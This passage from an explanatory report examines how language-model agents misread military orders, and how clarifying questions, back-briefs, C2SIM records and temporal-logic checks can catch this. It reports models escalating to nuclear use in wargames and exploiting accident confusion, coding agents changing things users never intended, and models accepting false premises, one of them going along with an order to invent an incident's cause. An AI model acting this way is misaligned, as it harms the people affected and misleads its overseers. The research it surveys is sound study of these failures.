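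Models also treated descriptions as instructions. Claude, playing a rising power, cited "the instruction that 'this opportunity may not come again'" as a reason it had to press its advantage. That phrase only describes the situation, and a leader could equally take it as a reason for care. Orders contain many such remarks, especially in the situation section, and the people who write them don't mean each one as a task.

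The hidden scale caused a different problem with thresholds. A threat to destroy cities ranks at 850, above an actual campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes at 725. Claude chose the threat in one game and described it as "staying below actual nuclear use", which is correct in ordinary English. But if Payne counted every action at or above 450 as tactical nuclear use, as his definition implies, that threat counts as use. He reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games. Players threatened cities only three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so excluding such threats probably would not lower the total much, but the counts for individual models are less certain. The model and the scorer used the same words to cover different actions, as a company and its battalion may do with "deny".

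The measure of honest signalling is loose for a related reason. Payne counted an action as matching the declared intention if the two were within 50 points on the scale. GPT-5.2's actions matched in 75 percent of cases, Claude's in 72 percent and Gemini's in 50 percent. But a formal protest and a border incursion, both near the bottom of the scale, are less than 50 points apart, so a player could announce a protest, carry out an incursion and still be counted as honest.

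Some signals were more clearly misread. Claude's actions usually matched its announcements at low levels of conflict, but 70 percent of its actions in the middle range went further than announced. GPT-5.2 detected this pattern and attributed it to "poor self-calibration" rather than a deliberate policy. Gemini detected that GPT-5.2's threats and actions often did not match, but predicted a conventional attack on the turn when it was hit with nuclear weapons.

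The game also included accidents, in which the software occasionally replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one and told only the player responsible. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear attacks began as lesser choices that the software escalated, although some of the paper's footnotes describe them as the model's own decisions. The opponent saw only the attack. Players could have explained an accident in their public statements, but in several cases they reasoned that the confusion was useful to them.

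### From simulation to service

The rules of these games made some of the results more likely. In Payne's game, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to how much more escalatory it was. No player chose any of the eight available concessions, which Payne finds puzzling and somewhat alarming, but a player who made one would usually have lost territory. Drinkall accepts that his list of 30 actions, 15 of them strikes, may have encouraged aggression, and that his study has no human baseline. Lamparth and colleagues had earlier given the Taiwan scenario to national security experts, which provides a partial baseline for that scenario. According to Payne's summary of their results, the models were significantly more aggressive than the people and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

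None of the three experiments included a headquarters staff to review the model's proposals. In a headquarters, a lawyer or an intelligence officer might stop a proposed strike on a hospital within minutes, and the battalion commander could correct a wrong assumption about the bridge. The rates from these simulations therefore describe what a model proposes before review, not how often harm would follow. The artificial setting could also change the proposals, since a model may act more recklessly if it treats the crisis as a game, or more carefully if it recognises a test.

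Newer models have replaced all the ones in these studies, and a result for GPT-4o may not apply to GPT-6 Astra. But armed forces do not always replace their models as quickly, so an old result may describe a tool that is still in use. According to Drinkall, GPT-4o was cleared for classified U.S. government systems in January 2025, and Scale AI had adapted Llama 3 for military planning two months earlier. Researchers are still building tests of this kind, such as *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which covers arms control and proliferation as well as escalation.

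Defenders of simulation can reply that no other evidence is available. Nobody can start a nuclear crisis to see what a model advises, and Payne points out that models can play thousands of games, while history has few cases. He adds that researchers must first establish where models reason like people and where they don't. The reply is convincing for nuclear war and strikes on hospitals. If a model bombs a refugee camp in a simulation, that at least proves it can make that choice under those instructions, which a commander would want to know before relying on the model.

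The reply is weaker for ordinary orders, because an army can test those safely in a peacetime exercise with a real staff. It can give a model the order about the bridge in several phrasings and compare the model's choices with what the commander expected, as Shattuck did with human officers.

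## Clarifying questions, readback and back-briefs

Armed forces also routinely check whether subordinates have understood an order before anyone acts on it. In a readback, the recipient repeats a message word for word as soon as it arrives. In a confirmation brief, right after the commander issues an order, subordinate leaders explain in their own words what they have to do, why, and how their part fits with their neighbours'. Once they have a plan, they give a back-brief describing how they will carry out the task. In a rehearsal, they walk through the operation together, often over a model of the ground.

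| Check | What it can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Readback | A misheard word, number or call sign | A word that both sides heard correctly but understand differently |
| Confirmation brief | A wrong idea of the task or its purpose | A bad plan, since there isn't one yet |
| Back-brief | A plan built on a wrong reading | A misunderstanding about something the plan doesn't mention |
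| Rehearsal | Clashes between units over timing, triggers and who decides | Anything the rehearsal leaves out, such as a dead radio |

If the company commander at the bridge reads the battalion's order back perfectly, the battalion commander learns that all fifteen words arrived, but not what the company takes "deny" to mean. If the company commander instead back-briefs that he will blow the bridge when the enemy gets close, a battalion commander who wanted to keep that decision will catch the mistake at once.

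Readback is an even weaker test of a language model, because software can copy a sentence perfectly without interpreting it. It is still useful for voice orders, since speech recognition can turn "fifteen" into "fifty". A model can also restate the task, show its plan or run the plan in simulation, but a restatement helps only if it would differ under each reading of the order. "I will secure the crossing by first light and prepare to deny it" is fluent but useless, because it leaves "deny" ambiguous. "I will prepare charges and fire them only on your order, assuming the brigade doesn't need the bridge afterwards" states an interpretation and an assumption that the commander can correct.

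### Readback errors in air traffic control

Published figures on readback errors in military radio are hard to find, but American researchers have counted such errors on air traffic control tapes since the early 1990s. A controller gives an aircraft a clearance, such as a new altitude, heading or radio frequency. The pilot reads it back, and the controller listens for mistakes.

*An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) examined 47 hours of tape from centres that handle aircraft between airports. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) examined 48 hours of tape from approach control, which handles aircraft arriving at and leaving busy airports. The last two rows below are calculated from the counts in these two papers.

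| | Between airports | Approach control |
|---|---|---|
| Clearances | 3,576 | 9,409 |
| Readback errors | 27 | 81 |
| Errors the controller missed | 3 (11%) | 32 (40%) |
| 95 percent confidence interval for the share missed | 4–28% | 30–50% |
| Missed errors per 10,000 clearances | 8 | 34 |

Pilots rarely made mistakes in either setting, but controllers caught them much less reliably around airports. In *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors*, Cardosi, Falzarano and Han (1998) report that controllers corrected an average of 66 percent of mistakes across all kinds of control, but only 50 percent on the frequencies for aircraft moving on the ground. They suggest that the controller's workload at the time may explain the difference, though tapes can't confirm it. If they are right, readback in a headquarters will work worst when the staff are busiest.

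Some misunderstandings also don't show up on the tapes. In the approach control sample, pilots gave a full readback to only 60 percent of messages, and a pilot who answers "roger" to a misheard clearance leaves no error to count. In one incident report, a controller refused a request to fly straight to a navigation beacon with "unable, direct", and a pilot heard "when able, direct". The first officer replied with just the flight number, so the controller had no chance to notice the mistake.

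Error rates also depend on what counts as an error. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity*, applied stricter rules to tapes from 2006 and found that about 67 percent of pilots' responses left something out. About 4 percent changed the content, although the wording doesn't make clear what the 4 percent is a share of.

Longer messages lead to more readback errors. In Cardosi's sample, clearances with five or more pieces of information made up 4 percent of the total but 26 percent of the readback errors. Prinzo and colleagues recommend no more than three topics in a transmission. A back-brief of a whole battalion plan covers far more than three, so the commander may do better to hear it in parts.

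Software can help check readbacks. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023) describes a detector that combined written rules with a trained classifier and caught 81 percent of readback errors in real recordings from Icelandic airspace. *SCOPE* (2026) uses a language model. In one example, the controller gave a heading of 330 and the pilot read back 30. The language model caught the error, which another component of the system had missed. In a second example, the pilot changed the wording but kept the essential content, and the language model correctly accepted a readback that the other component had flagged. Two selected examples don't show how often the model is right. A check on back-briefs would need the same tolerance for rewording, because subordinates are supposed to use their own words.

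### When a model should ask

A question costs time, so a model shouldn't ask about everything. Let *p* be the chance that its reading is wrong, *r* the chance that an answer fixes it, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong reading, and *c* the cost of the delay. If the model acts at once, its expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks first, it pays *c* for certain, and a wrong reading survives with probability *p* × (1 − *r*), so its expected loss is *c* + *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*. Asking is therefore better when

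> p × r × L > c

Suppose the model planning for the company at the bridge has read enough of the brigade's order to bring *p* down to 0.20. The battalion commander is on the radio and usually answers clearly, so *r* is 0.9. If the loss from a wrong reading is 100 and the loss from a ten-minute delay is 5, the value of asking is 0.20 × 0.9 × 100 = 18. This is more than 5, so the model should ask.

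If the model wrongly estimates *p* at 0.02, it calculates a value of 1.8 and does not ask. The true chance of error is still 0.20, so not asking has an expected loss of 20, compared with 7 for asking.

With these numbers, the model should ask whenever *p* exceeds 5 ÷ 90, or about 5.6 percent. It doesn't need an exact estimate, because 10 percent and 60 percent lead to the same decision. But an overconfident model can estimate *p* below the threshold for the very orders it misreads. The rule therefore depends on well-calibrated confidence, meaning that about 98 in 100 of the readings a model holds with 98 percent confidence are right.

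In 2023, Allen Ren and colleagues at Princeton and Google had a language model choose a robot's next step and ask for help when more than one option passed a threshold. If someone told the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there were two bowls on the counter, both options could pass, and the robot would then ask for help. The researchers set the threshold using practice cases with known answers, so that the right option would pass as often as they specified. Newer models have replaced the ones they used, but the method still avoids trusting a model's confidence without checking it. Its guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the practice cases, which armies can't count on in a war.

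A single value for *L* also assigns every error the same loss, even though some errors, such as a mistaken demolition, can't be undone. A more exact rule would multiply the chance of each error by its own loss and add up the results.

The model also has to choose what to ask. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies information gain, a measure of how much an answer should reduce uncertainty. In the earlier bridge example, the invented probabilities were 55 percent that the company may destroy the bridge only on order, 30 percent that it must keep it standing, and 15 percent that the company commander may decide. "Will you give the order for demolition yourself?" splits the possibilities 55 to 45 and should yield 0.99 bits, where one bit is the information from an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. "May the company commander decide alone?" splits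 them 15 to 85 and should yield 0.61 bits. Yet the second question may be worth more, because it guards against the error that nobody can reverse, and information gain takes no account of harm.

In the paper's example, the agent asks a clarifying question after its first request to another program fails because information is missing. A demolition request with a plausible entry in every field would succeed, so an agent that waited for a failure would never ask about it.

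### How often models ask and what they gain

Models seldom ask clarifying questions unless prompted to, as Su and Cardie found with ambiguous trivia questions. Agents that can change files and running systems also often guess instead of asking.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents routine maintenance jobs such as deleting old files and undoing a software release. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 jobs, varying how clearly it stated the action and the target, and how far the damage from a mistake would spread. A script then compared the system before and after each run. In runs where the agent acted, it changed something the user hadn't meant it to change or went further than necessary 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the time, across five combinations of agent and model. Nearly all the instructions were deliberately incomplete,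 so the rate would be lower in ordinary work.

Under the rule for asking, higher stakes (a larger *L*) should produce more questions and fewer immediate actions. But hints that a mistake would affect shared or live systems barely reduced the agents' tendency to act. If military agents behave in the same way, telling one that this is the brigade's only bridge may not make it stop and ask.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, varied the kind of information that was missing. They ran five models in four harnesses (the software that supplies a model with context and runs its tools) on 48 tasks, for 20,160 runs in total. Each task had one complete version and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing.

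Unclear goals cut the share of tasks completed by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints cut it by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73.0 points. Part of that fall is unavoidable, because agents were scored on rules that nobody had told them. But a newcomer to a unit can fail in the same way, by finishing the job while breaking a rule that everyone else took for granted.

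Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. They replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the same agent's average result on the complete version. By this estimate, clarification could help agents complete much of the unfinished work but would not prevent most constraint violations. This is probably because an agent gets stuck and has to ask when the goal is missing, but can carry on without noticing that a constraint is missing.

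A comparison between missing and ambiguous goals supports this. Without answers, agents succeeded less often with a missing goal than with an ambiguous one. When the estimated benefit of answers was included, their estimated success rate was higher with a missing goal, because they gained more from asking questions. An officer who hasn't decided on a priority may therefore do better to leave the line blank than to write something vague.

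In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) wrote 30 business scenarios with three ambiguities in each. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote questions about the ambiguities, and three management experts answered them. Gemini then recommended a decision for each scenario with none, two or all three of the ambiguities resolved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the recommendations from 1 to 5.

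The average score for respecting constraints rose from 3.15 when no clarifying questions were answered to 4.53 when all of them were. Some of the gain may come from the measure itself, which scores compliance with constraints that the answers made explicit. In the published example, about launching an AI companion, Gemini recommended the same option before and after clarification and changed only its reasons and its implementation plan.

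Scores for how easily a manager could act on the advice did not change significantly. A commander therefore can't tell from how ready a plan looks whether anyone has answered the questions behind it. The four models tested identified between 83 and 96 percent of the ambiguities, but the researchers had told the models that each scenario contained exactly three, so the study can't show how often models ask unprompted.

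The quality of the questions also matters. *LHAW* (2026) gave agents long tasks with information removed, along with a tool for asking a simulated user questions. In trials where the agent asked at least one question, a model acting as judge found unnecessary questions in 38 percent of GPT-5.2's trials and too little clarification in 31 percent of those with Gemini models. Although the simulated user was ready to supply everything in the original instruction, the agents still performed worse than they did with complete instructions. The most common fault was packing several questions into one, a problem also familiar to air traffic researchers.

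A good question must also go to someone who can answer it. *Asking What Matters* (2026) treats this, in software work, as a separate problem from choosing what to ask. In the bridge case, the battalion commander can say who may order the demolition, but he may not know whether the brigade will want the bridge on Thursday. For that question, *r* is low until somebody reaches the brigade.

### Agreement with a false premise

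A model may also accept a wrong answer to a clarifying question. Researchers call this tendency to go along with a user's mistakes sycophancy. Ozturk Birim and colleagues tested for it by planting one false premise in each of three scenarios whose ambiguities they had already resolved.

| Planted premise | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek 3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Broad market adoption" of a product for worldwide loneliness means 100 users in a month | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Challenged |
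| Half of all bottle customers must switch to tubes while bottle sales stay at 100 percent | Noticed it, then tried to comply | Challenged | Accepted | Challenged |
| Staff must invent the cause of an incident to meet a deadline | Challenged | Challenged | Accepted | Challenged |

Each row covers only one scenario, so these results are examples and can't give a rate for any model. The pattern is still plausible. Three models objected to an order to lie, and only one objected to a target that made no sense for the strategy. Commanders will presumably make ordinary mistakes much more often than they order a lie. If a tired battalion commander tells the model that the bridge will carry tanks, but the engineers' report in the same file gives a limit of 20 tonnes, the model needs to point out the conflict even though the commander has just answered its question.

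### Answering with several labelled readings

Instead of asking a clarifying question, a model can also answer each reading separately. Saparina and Lapata train a model to list up to five interpretations of a request, each followed by its own answer. In one of their examples, "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget may apply to both kinds of film or only to thrillers. The order "Destroy the radar and the command post east of the canal" is ambiguous in the same way.

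They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and training favours those with higher scores. For an ambiguous request, the score is the share of valid answers that the model found, so finding two out of three scores two-thirds. For a clear request, it is the share of the model's answers that are right, so giving one correct answer and one invented alternative scores a half. This teaches the model to list several readings when there are several and one otherwise. The training data is cheaper to collect because it needs to include the valid answers but not a description of each reading.

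On questions about a text and on database queries, the trained model, which has 4 billion parameters, covered more of the valid answers than the methods Saparina and Lapata compared it with. Human evaluators found its interpretations meaningful and said they explained the answers. But the two main test sets had only 123 and 131 ambiguous requests, most with two or three valid answers, and none of the tests involved a commander's unstated purpose.

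For the bridge, such a model would give the company commander three short plans, labelled "keep it standing", "destroy on order" and "destroy on your own judgement". He might recognise the right one at once or see that he had to call the battalion. All three plans need defensive positions and planned fires, so an agent could start on those while it waited and leave the charges until someone had chosen a plan.

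A list of plans, one for each reading of an order, helps only if the correct reading is on it. It also leaves the choice to a person who may know no more than the model does. The number of plans multiplies with each ambiguity, so three readings of "deny", two of "crossing" and two of "first light" make twelve plans. Asking one good question is then faster.

### Mistakes that survive a check

A restatement can repeat the commander's own mistake. Cardosi, Falzarano and Han found 407 communication errors in 386 incident reports that pilots and controllers had submitted voluntarily. In 18 percent of these errors, the usual pattern was that the controller gave the wrong clearance, the pilot read it back correctly, and the controller didn't notice the mistake. One controller gave a heading of 200 degrees when he meant 050. The percentage can't be applied to radio traffic in general, because people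 mostly report errors that have consequences.

A battalion commander who writes "secure" when he means "seize" will hear "secure" in the back-brief and approve it. A model can make the mistake harder to notice by repeating it in better prose. He is more likely to catch it if the back-brief describes what will happen ("we will stay on the near bank") instead of repeating his verb.

A correct back-brief also doesn't guarantee correct action. In the approach control tapes, one pilot read back the right radio frequency, dialled the wrong one, and had to call the controller again. Shattuck's company commanders had all briefed their orders back, but nearly half of their later decisions still didn't match the battalion commander's intent. Mythos 5 often attacked even though it identified the harm when asked. Someone should therefore compare an agent's back-brief with the requests it sends. A rehearsal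 in simulation is the best way to do this, because the staff can watch what the agent does.

Even questions that each pass the rule can together overload a headquarters. If twelve agents each ask ten questions an hour, the staff gets one every thirty seconds, which uses up their attention and raises *c* for every other question. People also stop reading the questions. Ji and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 percent of its permission requests. Many of those requests are presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't measure carelessness, but Anthropic gives approval fatigue as a reason to reduce their number.

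The wording of a question can help get a considered answer. An officer may say yes to "May I prepare the charges?" out of habit, but "Who may fire the charges, you or the company commander?" can't be answered with a yes, so the officer has to think for a moment.

### When nobody can answer

If the radio is dead, *r* is zero and the model gains nothing by asking, however doubtful its reading of the order. The rule doesn't determine whether the model should then act on its best guess, wait, or do only what it can undo. The commander has to settle that beforehand in standing guidance for subordinates who can't reach him.

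Standing guidance in effect answers the question early, when waiting for an answer does little harm. Suppose the harm from delay is 5 at nine in the evening and 30 at five in the morning, when the company has little time left to prepare. At *p* = 0.20, the value of asking is 18 at both times, so the question is worth asking in the evening but not in the morning. A staff should therefore have its model list anything unclear in the order as soon as it arrives, and put the answers into the guidance.

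For the bridge, the guidance might read:

> If you lose contact for 20 minutes, continue the defence and keep the bridge standing. If enemy vehicles start to cross, the company commander decides whether to destroy it. No software may send the order to fire.

This guidance sets a default, a trigger, who has the authority, and how long a silence must last before it counts. It suits a brigade that wants to attack across the river on Thursday, but a withdrawing brigade would probably want the opposite default, so guidance copied from last week's operation could be worse than having none.

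Guidance also can't cover everything, and it is written in ordinary language, so a model can misread it like any other order. "Start to cross" might mean that the first vehicle is on the bridge or that it has reached the near bank. But the staff can test the wording by cutting the agent's link during a simulated run and checking whether the bridge is still standing at the end.

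## Structured orders and automatic checking

Models still receive clarifications and standing guidance as ordinary prose. A more drastic remedy for ambiguity is to write orders in a formal language, in which each expression has one fixed meaning, and have software check plans against those orders.

### The argument against plain language

Freestone describes four routes an agent can take from words to action, and argues that plain language is unsuited to commanding machines by any of them. He treats communication as an attempt to control a receiver's behaviour without force, and compares languages by how complex their commands can be, how ambiguous they are, and how much context the receiver needs.

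| | Complexity | Ambiguity | Context the receiver must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday language | High | Always some | A great deal |
| Military orders | High | Less, thanks to training and set formats | Less, but still some |
| Programming languages | High | Almost none | None |

People evolved to talk to rivals as well as allies, so Freestone expects some vagueness and deception in everyday language. Leaving things to context also saves effort. A programmer and a computer have no conflicting interests, so designers could remove these features from programming languages.

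Some of the missing context is so ordinary that people don't notice they are supplying it. Freestone borrows an example from the psychologist Steven Pinker. A reader who is told that Ralph is an elephant and that elephants have tusks will conclude that Ralph has his own tusks, although the two statements would also allow one set shared by the whole species. The order "A and B Companies will post a guard" relies on the same kind of knowledge, since it could mean one shared guard or one for each company.

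Freestone concludes that "while the models will improve, the medium (NL) will not", where NL stands for natural language. The earlier bridge calculation partly supports him, since even a model with perfect estimates was wrong 45 percent of the time.

Armies already give orders in plain language, and most routine ones presumably work. Freestone accepts this and attributes it to the training, background and trust that soldiers share, but he wants a stricter standard for machines than for people. That standard is a policy choice and doesn't follow from the nature of language. If an agent misread orders no more often than a lieutenant, the case against using it would need another basis, such as the risk of many units making the same error at once.

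A staff can also give a model context. Freestone concedes that training a model on military jargon and doctrine would help it interpret commands, and that a model able to keep learning from its user would misunderstand much less. This weakens his conclusion, because errors depend on what the receiver knows as well as on the words, and so can become rarer without a change of medium.

The third reply is that the person who writes a formal order can also leave things out. A programming language requires the programmer to state everything the computer needs to run the program, but that may not include everything the commander wanted. For example, a program that fires the charges at 0540 is complete and unambiguous, but it will still destroy a bridge that the brigade needs on Thursday.

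### Battle management languages and C2SIM

Armies began work on formal orders long before they had language models. A battle management language is a formal language for orders and reports, designed so that each expression has one meaning for people and machines. The U.S. Army set out the idea in 2001, and allied countries then worked on a shared version. Reus, Mevassvik and colleagues (2008) describe its aim as unambiguous exchange between command systems, simulations and robotic forces. A NATO group demonstrated an early form in 2007 by connecting command software to simulations.

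Training was a large part of the motive for structured orders. In a computer-assisted exercise, a staff writes an order on its command system, and somebody has to retype it for the simulator that moves the virtual troops. When several countries and simulators are involved, the retyping takes many people and introduces errors.

The current standard is C2SIM, short for Command and Control Systems – Simulation Systems Interoperation. The Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization approved it in 2020, along with an extension for land operations. *C2SIM in nutshell*, a guide from the Dutch research organisation TNO, explains that the standard specifies the information that systems must exchange but not how they transmit it.

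An order in such a language is a set of task records. An early grammar by Ulrich Schade and Michael Hieb gave each task a slot for the action, the person ordering it, the unit carrying it out, whatever the action affects, the place, the start, the end and the purpose. Each slot accepts only certain kinds of entry. The action comes from a fixed list of defined verbs, a unit has an identifier that every system recognises, and a place is a set of coordinates or a named feature on the map. Each task also has a label that other tasks can refer to, so an order can specify that one task starts when another ends.

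The simplified, invented record below shows the river-crossing order in that style. "Not stated" marks details that the fifteen-word order doesn't specify.

| Field | Task T1 | Task T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered by | Battalion commander | Battalion commander |
| Carried out by | A Company | A Company |
| Action | Secure | Deny |
| Object | Road bridge | Road bridge |
| Start | In place by 0540 | Not stated |
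| End | Not stated | Not stated |
| Purpose | Not stated | Not stated |

The record already contains two guesses, that "the crossing" is a bridge and that "first light" is 0540.

The start field for T2 forces the officer to make a decision about the bridge, because it requires a time, an event or somebody's order, and "be prepared" is none of these. Entering "when the battalion commander orders it" leaves the decision to the commander. With "when enemy vehicles reach the far bank", the company has to judge whether that has happened. The action field is much less useful here because it accepts "deny", which is no clearer there than in the order.

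The field forces a decision only if the software or the staff rejects a blank entry and the right person fills it in. A language model that completes the record can invent an entry. *OrbitTAMP* (2026), a system that turns written commands into manoeuvres for a spacecraft approaching another, addresses this by instructing its model to leave a field unspecified if the command doesn't support an entry. It also returns failed checks to the model for another attempt. If a staff used the same retry process for orders, a check that required a start time might lead the model to make one up, so a missing decision should go back to an officer instead.

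These languages have not replaced written orders, partly because their designers meant them to connect software. The NATO validation work that preceded the 2020 standard covered six simulations and only one command system. The languages also leave much interpretation to later steps. MSCOE, NATO's centre for modelling and simulation, notes that orders in the older coalition language are high-level, and that most simulations of individual vehicles and soldiers need another component to break those orders into smaller tasks. That component has to turn an instruction such as "secure" into specific actions for each tank.

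It has also been difficult to express enough detail in structured orders. *Lessons Learned Implementing the C2Sim Standard* describes how a U.S. Army test centre used a draft of the standard in a 2019 exercise. Engineers had to write many of the troops' behaviours directly into the translation software, where the command system could not change them, and they suggested adding more fields to the standard. The final version may have improved on this.

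But more fields would make orders slower to write, and mission command relies on leaving some of them open. A commander can explain in two sentences why the bridge matters and how much risk it is worth. A purpose field can refer to Thursday's attack but can't easily convey the rest. Freestone concludes that no language yet works both for people talking to people and for people instructing machines.

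### Checking a plan by logic

A plan can violate an order even when the record of that order is complete. To check the plan, engineers can write a requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, and use software to test whether the plan meets the requirement.

Suppose the brigade adds a sentence to the order: "Do not destroy the bridge until brigade authorises it." In temporal logic this becomes

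> (not destroy) W authorised

W means that the first part holds until the second occurs, if it ever does. Logicians call it "weak until" to distinguish it from the ordinary "until", written U. English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, give the usual definition of U for a sequence of time steps. The formula *p* U *q* is true at step *i* if *q* is true at some step *k*, no earlier than *i*, and *p* is true at every step from *i* up to but not including *k*. The weak version also allows *q* never to happen:

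> p W q = (p U q) or (always p)

Four possible nights show the difference.

| What happens | With W | With U |
|---|---|---|
| Brigade authorises at 0400, company destroys the bridge at 0410 | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Company destroys the bridge at 0330, brigade authorises at 0400 | Broken | Broken |
| Brigade never authorises, bridge stands | Satisfied | Broken |
| Brigade authorises at 0200 and cancels at 0300, company destroys the bridge at 0400 | Satisfied | Satisfied |

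On the third night the company follows its orders exactly, but under the version with U the requirement is still broken because the brigade stayed silent. The English word "until" doesn't distinguish between the two versions.

A program called a model checker can then test the plan. Engineers describe the plan as a set of situations, such as "charges laid, no authorisation", and the steps that lead from one to another. The checker follows every possible path through them and either proves that no path breaks the formula or produces one that does.

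In the agents' earlier work order, "Task: demolish bridge. Time: 0540", the checker would find that the charges could go off at 0540 even if the brigade had sent no authorisation. A rehearsal would expose this only if it happened to include a night without authorisation, whereas the checker covers every sequence of events the description allows.

The proof applies only to that description, so it doesn't account for an enemy shell setting off the charges if the description leaves out that possibility. The formula also permits a company to ignore the authorisation and leave the bridge standing, because it forbids early destruction but never requires destruction. A commander who wanted the bridge destroyed would need a second formula, preferably with a deadline.

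The formula also leaves open who may authorise the demolition. The checker treats "authorised" as a label that is true or false at each step, and the formula does not specify whether a message from the brigade's duty officer makes it true. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), which defines the translation task for a related kind of logic, allows the meanings of such symbols to stay implicit, so a reader has to infer them from context. The labels can therefore reintroduce the dependence on context that Freestone objects to in plain language.

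The fourth night in the table raises the question of whether authority lapses. The formula is satisfied because its restriction ends for good once the brigade has authorised the demolition. If the brigade should be able to cancel, the staff needs a different requirement:

> always (if destroy, then authority is in force)

Here the label is true only while the permission is in effect, so destroying the bridge at 0400 breaks the rule. Somebody still has to decide whether the permission expires at dawn, when the brigade changes its plan, or only when the brigade cancels the permission.

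### How accurately models translate into logic

Few staff officers can write temporal logic, so researchers use language models to translate ordinary language into it. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 5,900 pairs of sentences and formulas. It counted a translation as correct if it was logically equivalent to the original formula, even if it looked different.

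| Model | Instructions only | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.7% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 59.4% |
| Mistral Medium | 51.3% | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.5% | 46.7% |

The sentences used placeholders such as "prop_1" instead of naming real things such as bridges or brigades. When the researchers turned some of them into instructions for a robot moving between coloured regions, Opus 4.7 did best of the five models, getting 48.4 percent right.

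These rates are probably too pessimistic for a rule as simple as the one about the bridge. Software generated the test formulas at random, and some nested up to nine operators, such as "always" and "until", inside one another. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. Sentence length made little difference once the researchers accounted for complexity, so a short order is not necessarily safe to translate.

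The test also showed how easily rewording changes a requirement. Three language models had paraphrased the original sentences, with instructions to preserve the exact meaning. People then reviewed the paraphrases that none of the five tested models had translated correctly, and rewrote 29.3 percent of all the paraphrases. Average success rates rose by about ten percentage points, because many of the apparent translation errors had come from the rewording.

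English and colleagues divide the work into steps, which helps locate the errors. A system finds the phrases that refer to actions or things, then translates the logical structure that connects them. It also has to match each phrase to something in the environment, a step they call "grounding". In one of their warehouse examples, the system has to recognise that "the glass for alcoholic beverage" is the item listed as a wine glass.

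The structure of an instruction is the easy part to translate, and a small model trained for the purpose got it right in up to 100 percent of cases. But when English and colleagues combined the best available component for each step, the best complete system scored 54.4 percent on instructions for search and rescue, 60.1 percent for traffic lights and 46.2 percent for the warehouse.

Even these figures may be too high. They are almost identical to the share of cases in which a formula correctly accepted one sample sequence of events and rejected another, and a wrong formula can pass such a short test. In the warehouse, no model matched every phrase in a sentence to the right item more than 13 percent of the time. Those models were small and are now old, the newest being GPT-4.1 mini, so current ones may do considerably better. But this matching, or grounding, is also the hardest part of interpreting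 an order, because "the crossing" has to refer to a particular bridge and "brigade" to a particular officer.

The results give mixed support to the reply that a staff can supply context. When the prompt included a full description of the environment, GPT-4.1 mini matched 34 percent of warehouse phrases, up from 24 percent, but its score on traffic lights fell from 67 to 28 percent. Those prompts also contained three worked examples instead of nine, which may explain some of the fall. *LTLGuard* (2026), a study of small models, found that their translations generally improved most when software both enforced the grammar of the logic and supplied examples relevant to the sentence, so a few well-chosen examples may help more than a long description.

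There seem to be no comparable accuracy figures for translating orders into C2SIM or a battle management language. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes a related system, in which a language model extracts tasks and the higher commander's intent from a five-part order, on the grounds that the order typically contains both. The model can extract the intent only if the commander wrote it down, and the order for the bridge doesn't state it. The model would also infer unstated tasks, which amounts to guessing.

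*Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (2025) works in the other direction, using several models to write the part of an order that describes how units will move. It classes this task as mostly rephrasing, with little ambiguity. The system looks up each unit's conditional actions in a separate table of decisions and triggers. This would help in the bridge example, because the "only if" condition would be recorded separately and be less likely to get lost.

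### When the proof is right and the translation is wrong

A checker compares a plan with a formula, so it can't detect that the formula misstates the order. In Bayat and colleagues' work with a robot, fewer than half of the instructions were translated correctly. When an instruction was translated correctly and their software could handle it, the software found a way to control the robot in 97.3 percent of cases, and the robot then satisfied the formula every time. If a mistranslated instruction had got through, the robot would have done the wrong thing just as reliably.

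Suppose a model translates the brigade's sentence into the correct formula but links "authorised" to a message from the battalion. The checker proves that the company will always wait for authorisation. The battalion commander then approves the demolition himself, and the company destroys the bridge without violating the formula.

Some mistakes are easier to notice. Bayat and colleagues' notation has U but not W, and one of the worked examples they gave the models translates "until" as U. If a model followed that example, its translation would require that the brigade eventually authorise the demolition. No plan can guarantee that, because the company doesn't control the brigade. Planning software would therefore report no solution, and somebody would probably look into it.

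To catch wrong formulas, their system translates each one back into English and asks the user to confirm it. Fixed rules do the translation, so a language model can't hide an error at this step. But the rules translate U as "holds until", which again leaves unclear whether the second event has to happen. In the bridge example, "destroy does not hold until authorised holds" would look right to an officer even if the label "authorised" referred to the wrong headquarters. The confirmation would be more useful if it spelled out each label, for example "authorised means that the brigade commander has sent the code word". Bayat and colleagues leave it to later work to determine how much such confirmation helps.

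### Limits on permissions

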